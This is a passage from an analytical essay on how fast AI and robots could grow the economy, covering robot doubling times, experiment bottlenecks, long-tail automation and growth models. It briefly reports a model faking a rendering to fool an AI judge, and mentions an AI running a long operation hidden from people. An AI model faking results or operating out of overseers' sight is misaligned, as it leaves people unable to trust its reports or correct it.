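These figures assume that the owners put everything the robots make into more robots and factories. In the comments under the forum version, one of the researchers acknowledges that their analysis assumes this too, whereas people today consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, and the stock in the top row would double only twice, to 4 million.

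Growth could also speed up, since manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. If it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some limit must stop it before then. Energy is one candidate for the first limit, because in the studies Davidson and Hadshar cite, energy industries had to double production between two and ten times to halve their costs.

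The third stage, very small machines, has the least evidence. Small things are generally faster to build than large ones, and fruit flies can double their numbers in days. Davidson and Hadshar infer that tiny machines might eventually double theirs in days or weeks. But a fruit fly cannot follow instructions or build a power station, as they partly acknowledge, and nobody has made a tiny machine that can build whatever its owner wants.

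### What American industrial data imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) and in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then works out the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow if it used all its output to expand.

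To illustrate the method, suppose a single industry produces $100 of goods a year with $70 of buildings and machines. It uses up $50 of those goods as inputs and $8 to replace worn-out equipment. If the owners turn the remaining $42 into new buildings and machines, the stock grows at a rate of 60% a year (42 divided by 70) and doubles in about 1.2 years with continuous compounding. Binder solves the same problem for all the industries at once, so that each produces exactly what the others need to grow.

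His results depend on how many hours factories run and on which costs he includes. In this table, each row adds an assumption to the ones above it:

| Assumptions | Doubling time with factories used as today | Doubling time with factories staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Owners pay for robots and computer chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
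| New factories and machines take time to come into use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's headline doubling time of about a year holds up well until people start consuming some of the output. The cost of the robots matters surprisingly little. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server can supply the computing for more than a hundred workers. If robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers changes that could make growth faster, such as leaving out everything factories provide only for human workers and putting up cheaper buildings that don't last as long.

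In an economy built for maximum growth, construction would rise from 4.7% of American output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Most of the jobs for machines would be in building, machining, assembly, metalworking and repair. By Binder's estimate, about a third of the tasks would involve movement and manual dexterity, and about half of that manual work would take place in factories, where engineers can arrange the workspace to suit robots.

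Such an economy would have little use for doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A long list of jobs that only people can do is therefore weak evidence against an industrial explosion if most are in personal services, and a much shorter list that included repairing power stations would be stronger evidence.

Today's economy can't start growing at that pace because it produces too much for consumers and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition while keeping consumption at or above its present level. He uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. Under his most plausible assumptions, energy production takes four to five years to double, even with full automation available from the first day, and about two more years to double again.

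Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold increase with human workers looks optimistic next to Binder's estimate. Even with no construction delays and almost everything reinvested, Binder's automated economy needs about five years of round-the-clock operation to raise energy production eightfold. AI-directed workers would also need a great deal of energy, and they would have no robots to help them.

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could hold back everything else. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so investors could afford to spend far more on them. But he conceded that his model might miss such a bottleneck because it groups chips with other products in a larger industry. A product with a small cost share can still be hard to make in larger quantities, and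 extra money may not shorten the wait for a machine that only one company knows how to build.

The calculation also assumes that AI can do the work. Binder argues that any system able to do every remote job could learn to operate machines, and that hardware is not the main obstacle. Brooks and Lee would dispute this because of the problems with touch and durability described earlier. If they are right, the doubling times would apply only after engineers solve those problems. Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but says they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

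### How fast factories could turn out robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), starts from actual factories and components instead of national accounts. Denain and Rivière assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, that demand for them is almost unlimited, and that human engineers and workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build robots.

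Manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Manufacturers also produced about 570,000 industrial robot arms, a much more mature product whose output was doubling about every eight years.

The scarcest components are reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's annual supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Cameras, batteries and bearings are much less scarce. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers facing huge demand could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030. But the figure of 20 to 40 reducers assumes fairly simple hands. A design like Tesla's, with about 50 actuators in each hand, could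 triple the number per robot.

New factories also take time to build, probably six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries, unless the robot maker converts a car plant. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Together they would cover roughly 10 square kilometres and employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, so neither land nor labour looks like a serious obstacle at that scale.

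Past emergencies suggest how much urgency can speed up production. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8 a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the United States still needed four years to build that industry from almost nothing. During the war in Ukraine, American and European production of artillery shells went from no growth to growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. Companies can't redirect whole industries as governments can in wartime, but the profits from a robot that replaced manual workers might be a stronger incentive than either war provided.

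If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. In Binder's model, where factories run day and night, the total number of robots passes 20 million after about four years, so the two forecasts are similar. Both include a slow start of several years. The main difference is that Binder also models what happens once robots build robots.

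Even if each of ten million robots did the work of three people, together they would add less than 1% to the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. But ten million is several times the number of soldiers in any army, and Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the same date. If someone could control these machines and wanted to use them for violence, production limits could stop offering much protection long before they stopped holding back economic growth.

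### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Binder's basic calculation requires no new science once the robots exist. Better robotic hands, shorter doubling times and tiny machines would all require research, which depends on experiments as well as thought. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, made this objection in a 2008 essay called *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that an AI that had read every paper on ageing could not deduce a cure, because many of the necessary facts are not in the papers. Finding them requires experiments, and experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to grow.

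Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepted much of this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed five things that can limit the returns to intelligence:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and machines;
- missing data;
- systems so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them well;
- human constraints, such as laws, clinical trial rules and habits;
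- the laws of physics.

Amodei still thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because a more intelligent researcher can choose better experiments and gradually find ways around some of the limits. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes somewhat further and suggests that a century of technological progress could happen in a few years.

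Such gains are possible only if experiments speed up too. Suppose a research project takes five months of thinking and five months of laboratory work. An AI that thought instantly would make the project only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the AI would also have to cut the laboratory work to one month, by running experiments in parallel or making some unnecessary.

Recent laboratory results show that AI can do this for some kinds of research. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a project with the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method of copying DNA. Human scientists tested the changes and sent back the results. This was an early case of AI directing human labour in research. The best version of the method was 79 times as efficient as the original. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks described an automated laboratory in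 which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds of experiments and reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%.

No human team could easily have planned and compared 36,000 reactions by hand, so this is good evidence against the strongest form of Kelly's argument. The AI still needed experiments, but it got through them much faster. However, both projects improved an existing process and had a result that was easy to measure. The companies also reported their own successes, so independent checks matter. In 2023, researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined the data disputed that any of them were new.

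Many experiments that matter for robots are harder to speed up. Figure discovered weaknesses in its robots' forearms only after the robots had worked in a car factory for months. A company could test a thousand robots at once and find the common faults within weeks, but a month of testing would not show how a robot will behave after ten years. Engineers can run parts hotter or under heavier loads to make them age faster, and simulations help where the physics is well understood. Where neither method works, the company has to wait or accept the risk. A commercial manufacturer would worry about recalls, while an army that needed a drone to work once could skip most of the testing.

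### Physical limits and human choices

Physical limits would end yearly doublings of the world economy fairly soon. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. If energy use grew in step with output, ten doublings would raise it to about 20,000 terawatts, a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover half the planet, more than all its land. Nuclear power would need less land but would add a dangerous amount of heat. Greater efficiency could delay this limit by a few doublings. Oil would run short much earlier. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large with today's methods would nearly exhaust it.

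These limits still leave room for an economy many times larger than today's, so they do little to support the view that physical change must be small. The harder disagreements are about what people would do. In Binder's calculation, the largest increase in the doubling time, from 1.5 years to 3.0, comes from consumption, and people decide how much to consume. He expects firms and countries to reinvest heavily because those that don't will fall behind. But a society whose voters wanted better homes and shorter working lives might reinvest less.

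The supply of capital also depends largely on how much investors choose to put in. In a simple version of Binder's model, the economy doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of output in automated industry, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. The delay is only about seven years because early differences in investment matter less once the robots are multiplying. For the United States, 0.1% of output is about $30 billion a year, which a single large company could afford.

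Permits might be a more serious obstacle. Part of the gap between nine months to build a factory in China and two years or more in the West probably comes from rules and building practices, not engineering. Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength, and at least one country would allow them. But a permissive country would still need chips, precision gears and machine tools, which come from a small number of suppliers. The governments that control those suppliers could slow that country down for years if they agreed to do so.

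Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because his input-output tables can show how quickly steel mills and power plants could multiply, but not whether investors, voters and governments would allow it.

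## Why the last tasks are hard to automate

Binder's calculation assumes that machines can do all the work, and sceptics doubt this even for cognitive tasks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues record their argument in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The sceptics said that even if AI could do more than 95% of human cognitive tasks, a long tail of highly important tasks might still require people, as happened with self-driving cars.

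The long tail of human-only tasks exists partly by definition, since an AI that surpasses people in 95% of domains can still fall short in the other 5%. But the tail can limit AI's effects for decades only if the remaining tasks stay hard to automate for that long, which depends on what makes them hard.

### Why rare cases are difficult

Most AI systems learn from examples, and there are few examples of rare cases. Suppose 95% of a job consists of familiar cases and the other 5% is split evenly among 1,000 rare kinds. Each rare kind turns up once in 20,000 cases, so a million recorded cases would include only about 50 examples. For a kind a thousand times rarer, developers would need a billion records to find 50 examples.

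Together, though, the rare kinds of cases come up often. Someone who handles 100 cases a day would see about five rare ones, almost always all of different kinds. An employer who had automated the familiar 95% would still need a person to handle the rest.

Rare cases are also hard to test. On American roads, roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving car twice as dangerous as the average driver would still have a 30% chance of covering 50 million miles without killing anyone.

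Mistakes often cost more in rare cases, because many of these cases are emergencies. Suppose a program saves a company 10 dollars per case, but in one case in 1,000 it makes a 20,000-dollar mistake that a person would have caught. These mistakes cost an average of 20 dollars per case, so the company loses money even though the program is right 99.9% of the time.

Some sceptics added that AI may run out of relevant training data. In follow-up interviews, two of them said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as humans do. People don't need examples of every rare case. A learner driver passes the test after a few dozen hours on the road, without having met a loose horse or a flooded underpass, and copes with them later by understanding what is going on. A shortage of examples is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a system that has to learn each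 case separately than for one that can reason about unfamiliar cases.

### How small errors add up

Small errors compound over long tasks, as the 32-step cyberattack and the dishwasher robot illustrated. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task in 37% of attempts (0.99 to the hundredth power). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in 90% of attempts.

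| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the longest task an agent can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long.

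The formula assumes that an agent never corrects its mistakes, but real models sometimes do. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. If it fixes only half, it succeeds 61% of the time. Human workers also make mistakes all the time and depend on catching them.

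But correcting errors takes extra steps, each of which can also go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If each operation has a 99% chance of success, the chance of finishing without an error is 82% for 20 operations and 45% for 80.

Some errors can't be undone. In the paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything in the outside world, when it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. An agent can redo a faulty calculation but can't unsend a message that somebody has read. The number of irreversible steps may therefore matter more than the length of the task.

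### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars seemed close to working long before anyone could hail one. In November 2007, six of them finished a 60-mile course through mock city traffic in a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009, and by late 2010 its cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

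Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, 11 years after the project began and 13 after the race. Rare situations probably account for much of the delay, but not all of it. A moderator in the institute's study suggested that regulators had also slowed self-driving cars. Money mattered too, since General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company Cruise in 2024 after spending billions of dollars on it.

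According to *Waymo*, from the Greek news site Liberal.gr, the company's paid rides have since risen from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, and it had entered seven of its ten cities at that point within the previous year. By September it was in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo took more than a decade to launch in its first city but months to add later ones, so most of what the system learned must have carried over from one city to the next.

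Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times from July to September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard's analysis of the company's reports to the state regulator (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). They helped roughly once every 200 miles driven, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Other problems need people on the spot. Liberal.gr reports that stalled cars in San Francisco sometimes require the police or fire service, and that federal agencies have investigated how the cars behave around school buses. In 2026 Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months.

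This help takes very little labour compared with driving. If each stop took two minutes of a remote helper's time, the stops in that quarter would take about 5,400 hours. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, which would have taken human drivers nearly 1.7 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. On these assumptions, remote helpers work about 0.3% of the hours that drivers would have worked, although the company also needs people to clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

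Waymo's safety record is good, though the evidence is limited. The company reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. California counts any contact, even slight, so the figure is hard to compare with those for human drivers, who rarely report minor scrapes. A study by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Deaths are so rare that nobody can yet draw firm conclusions about them.

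The sceptics' analogy is therefore much better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent limit. Where Waymo operates, the tail of cases that need human help shrank to what a remote team can handle, though about a decade later than expected. Some of those cases remain, and the rate of remote help did not fall over the summer of 2026. Human drivers also still provide nearly all rides. Liberal.gr's figures imply that Uber carries as many passengers in half an hour as Waymo did in a week.

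Driving is also an imperfect guide to cognitive work. A driving mistake can kill someone within a second, whereas a person can check a contract or a spreadsheet before anyone relies on it, so a higher error rate is acceptable in much office work. But driving is a single task that millions of people do in much the same way, so companies could afford to spend billions on automating it. Nobody will spend that much to automate settling marine insurance claims, so automating that work may depend on a general model learning to do it along with everything else.

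### Why there are still radiologists

Radiology seemed an even easier target, because the central task is looking at an image on a screen and describing it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", calling it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, American hospitals were short of radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published by Works in Progress in September 2025, reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year and that average pay had risen by 48% since 2015.

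Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the approved programs look for one condition in one type of image, and they often do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. This is an example of the long tail, since a radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong, including things nobody asked about. But insurers and regulators have also kept people in charge, and radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading images. Doctors also tend to order more scans when they become quicker to read.

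Radiology is therefore good evidence that a job can continue after its best-known task is automated. It is weaker evidence that the remaining tasks are technically hard to automate, because law and growing demand would have protected many radiologists even if the programs had been much better. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Most of the programs that disappointed hospitals were also specialised, so we can infer little from them about what a general model could do with the same images.

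### Tests on whole pieces of paid work

The most direct evidence about the tail in cognitive work comes from tests that give AI agents real jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, product designs, animated videos and data analyses. A typical project had taken 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. The agents received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's.

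The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the submissions contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that agents often could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

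The best score has risen very quickly since then. It reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and 41.3% by November 10, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the 41.3% score. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so the new version succeeded on about 56 more of the 240 projects.

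Better models explain only part of the increase. By July the testers were giving agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this critic improved results, which fits the arithmetic of error correction, but it also adds to the cost. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, so a client might save only $50 on a typical $200 job.

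Scores also depend heavily on how much of a job a test includes. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, compares AI with experienced professionals on single tasks from 44 occupations. The best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons at launch, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the autumn of 2025, AI agents were already close to professional standard on GDPval's tasks but failed nearly all the freelance projects. GDPval's tasks are shorter and more tightly specified than those projects, and an agent rarely has to keep a dozen files consistent.

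Epoch AI has also tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models earned 65% of the available marks on average, so a colleague would still have to find and finish the rest of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2, the model that leads on freelance projects.

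### The gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably

METR measures how AI models' reliability falls as tasks get longer, judging length by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In November 2025, METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost five times as long, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than twice as long.

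If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. The actual ratios were about four for the older model and eleven for the newer one. METR's estimate for the newer model is very uncertain, but a ratio that high suggests the model failed at some short tasks while completing some very long ones. That would mean its failures depend on the kind of task as well as its length, as we would expect if there were a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate.

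The same pattern is stronger in the freelance projects, where, according to the Center for AI Safety, a model's success rate does not fall as the time a professional needed rises. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. A longer time horizon in software work therefore doesn't show which other jobs a model can do.

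The gap between the two horizons can also be read as a delay. The 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If the 80% horizon grows at the same pace, a gap of four to eleven times means a delay of six months to two years. But the comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 shows that the 80% horizon doesn't always grow as fast, and many jobs need far better than 80% reliability. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the gap is hard to measure for the newest models.

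OpenAI's researchers often step in when coding agents work on longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how they use these agents, looks at successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of them involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and an intervention could be anything from rescuing the agent to a change of mind. Even so, these tasks all counted as successes, and OpenAI has privileged access to some of the best models and staff who know how to use them.

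An agent that needs one correction in six hours can still save a researcher most of a day. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. An agent that needs correcting would be much less useful where nobody is available to do it. This could be a large obstacle for an AI acting alone, for example in a long operation that has to stay hidden from people.

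### When many hard cases fall at once

Some long tails of human-only tasks have disappeared quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, which specialists wrote to be as hard as possible for AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but faulty problems can explain only a small part of the rise.

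Nobody had to collect thousands of examples of each kind of problem. Mazeika and colleagues explain why general models may differ in this way from earlier machines. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they moved to. A model with general skills might, because many tasks that look unrelated depend on the same abilities. If an agent fails at floor plans, games and websites because it can't check how its work looks, fixing that weakness may make it better at all three. The jump between two versions of Claude Fable is what we would expect if many failures shared a few causes.

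Mathematics was a favourable case, however, because a program can check an answer to a FrontierMath problem automatically, and developers can train models on any number of other problems with checkable answers. A client's reaction to a logo is much slower and more expensive to collect, and automatic checking of such work is still unreliable. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the freelance projects overestimated the success of two newer models by a factor of two to three. One of those models had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

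Tests also leave out much of the untidy work that makes up the tail. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require conversations with the client, teamwork or a long wait for results, because these are hard to score in a standard way. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in this index and in GDPval are so self-contained that high scores would not imply AI could take over whole professions. An agent that passed every project in the index might therefore still be unable to run a freelancer's business for a year.

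But work that is hard to score isn't necessarily hard to do. The index leaves out conversation, for example, yet AI models were better at it than professional fundraisers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Current models may already be able to do some of the untested work, though other parts may stay beyond them for many years. The few tasks most likely to remain hard to automate could matter a great deal. They are those where good feedback is slow or expensive and a single mistake can't be undone, such as leading a company through a crisis or negotiating the end of a war.

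## How a few unautomated tasks limit economic growth

Many economists expect a few human-only tasks to act as weak links and keep growth modest. This would happen only if those tasks stay human-only for a long time and the rest of the economy can't function without them. A simple model can show how much the second condition matters.

### A model with two tasks

Suppose a firm builds houses, and each house needs both a design and construction work. The firm can design 10 houses a year and build 10. An AI then starts producing unlimited designs for free. If nothing can replace construction work, the firm still finishes only 10 houses a year.

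Better designs could save some construction work, for example by using fewer parts or by keeping one crew from waiting for another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily design can replace construction work. When design becomes 1% cheaper relative to construction, firms use about σ% more of it relative to construction. If σ is 0, firms need the two in fixed proportions. Adding design while construction work stays fixed raises output up to a ceiling if σ is between 0 and 1, and without limit if σ is 1 or more.

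Here is what happens if σ is 0.5 and the firm starts by spending half its money on each task:

| Designs | Construction work | Houses finished | Share of spending on construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 13.3 | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 18.2 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 20 | 100% |

The price of design falls faster than the firm's use of it grows, so nearly all the spending shifts to construction, where nothing has improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Because of this shift, continued progress in one task matters less and less.

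The same model works for any number of tasks:

Y = (a₁Y₁^(−r) + a₂Y₂^(−r) + …)^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and a₁, a₂ and so on are weights for the tasks' importance. When σ is below 1, r is positive and every task is a weak link, meaning that total output falls to zero if the amount of any one task does.

### What unlimited output in some tasks is worth

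Now suppose that machines make some tasks unlimited, that these tasks accounted for a share s of all spending, and that the amount of every other task stays the same. An unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum. If firms pay for each task according to what it adds to output, each task's part of the sum equals its share of spending. The sum therefore shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Output is the sum raised to the power −1/r, so it rises by this factor:

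(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% more output | 2% more | 8% more |
| 60% | 1.3 times as much | 2.5 times | 39 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 20 times | 160,000 times |
| 98% | 2.7 times | 50 times | 6 million times |

The 2% row is Jones's example of infinite software. The other three rows are the imaginary economies described earlier, where machines take over 95 of 100 tasks and the last five account for 40%, 5% or 2% of spending. Automating 95% of tasks can therefore multiply output by anything from 1.3 to millions. Tasks depend on one another in every column, so showing that they do isn't enough to establish that the last tasks will keep growth modest. That also requires σ to be well below 1 or those tasks to have a large cost share.

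The formula also gives a one-time rise in output, not a growth rate. If an economy took 20 years to become 20 times as productive, it would grow by about 16% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown for that long. A 2.1-fold rise over the same period would add less than 4% a year. Human-only tasks could therefore limit output and still allow a long boom before the economy came close to that limit.

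### What displaced workers add

The formula leaves out people who can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If the building firm's designers retrained and doubled the amount of construction work, the firm would finish 40 houses instead of 20. In the most favourable case, where all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). For a 95% share, that turns the 20-fold gain at σ = 0.5 into a 400-fold gain, and the 2.1-fold gain at σ = 0.2 into a 42-fold gain.

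Real gains would be smaller, because most equipment can't change jobs and some workers can't either. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that output would rise by a little less than a fifth if AI did all cognitive labour with infinite productivity. They assume that such labour accounts for a third of American output and that σ is 0.3. If the displaced workers doubled the amount of physical labour while the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. That is two and a half times the first estimate, but still modest for infinite cognitive ability.

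### How automation has contributed to growth

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti also studied how much automation has contributed to growth so far. In their model, firms use machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at that moment. The benefit comes later, because the machines keep improving much faster than people.

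They combined official US data on output, wages and capital with estimates of the share of tasks that machines had taken over. Nobody had collected such estimates, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, and to judge how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. The estimated share for the private business sector rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

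Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, who hardly improved. They suggest that a graduate today is probably not much better than a 1950 graduate at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but existing kinds of machines had kept improving. The private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, and further improvements in those machines would have made little difference. On this account, the economy grew mainly because firms kept automating more tasks.

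The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as estimated, their minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The list of tasks also leaves out work that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, so it may overstate how much of today's work machines do. Jones and Tonetti treat such work as a new way of doing an old task.

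The main result has also changed. The January draft attributed essentially all productivity growth since 1950 to continued automation, while the March draft gives 87%. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". Part of the difference may come from their accounting method, which counts no gains when a task is first automated, only those from later improvements. It seems safe to say that automation has mattered a great deal, but we can't safely claim to know its share to within ten percentage points.

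### Which tasks machines take over next

To get these results, Jones and Tonetti have to assume that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which suggests that machines will first take over the tasks on which people spend the most effort.

As Narayanan pointed out, nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. There are also exceptions, since law and custom reserve some very expensive work, such as surgery, for humans. If firms actually automated the tasks that used little labour first, automation would account for less of past growth, and other improvements would account for more. The assumption is reasonable as a rough average over 70 years but a weak guide to which jobs AI will affect next.

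### Two simulated futures

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of the past. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The March 2026 draft gives these results:

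| | AI continues past automation | All industries become like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in yearly improvement | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not in the next 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
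| If people always keep about 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

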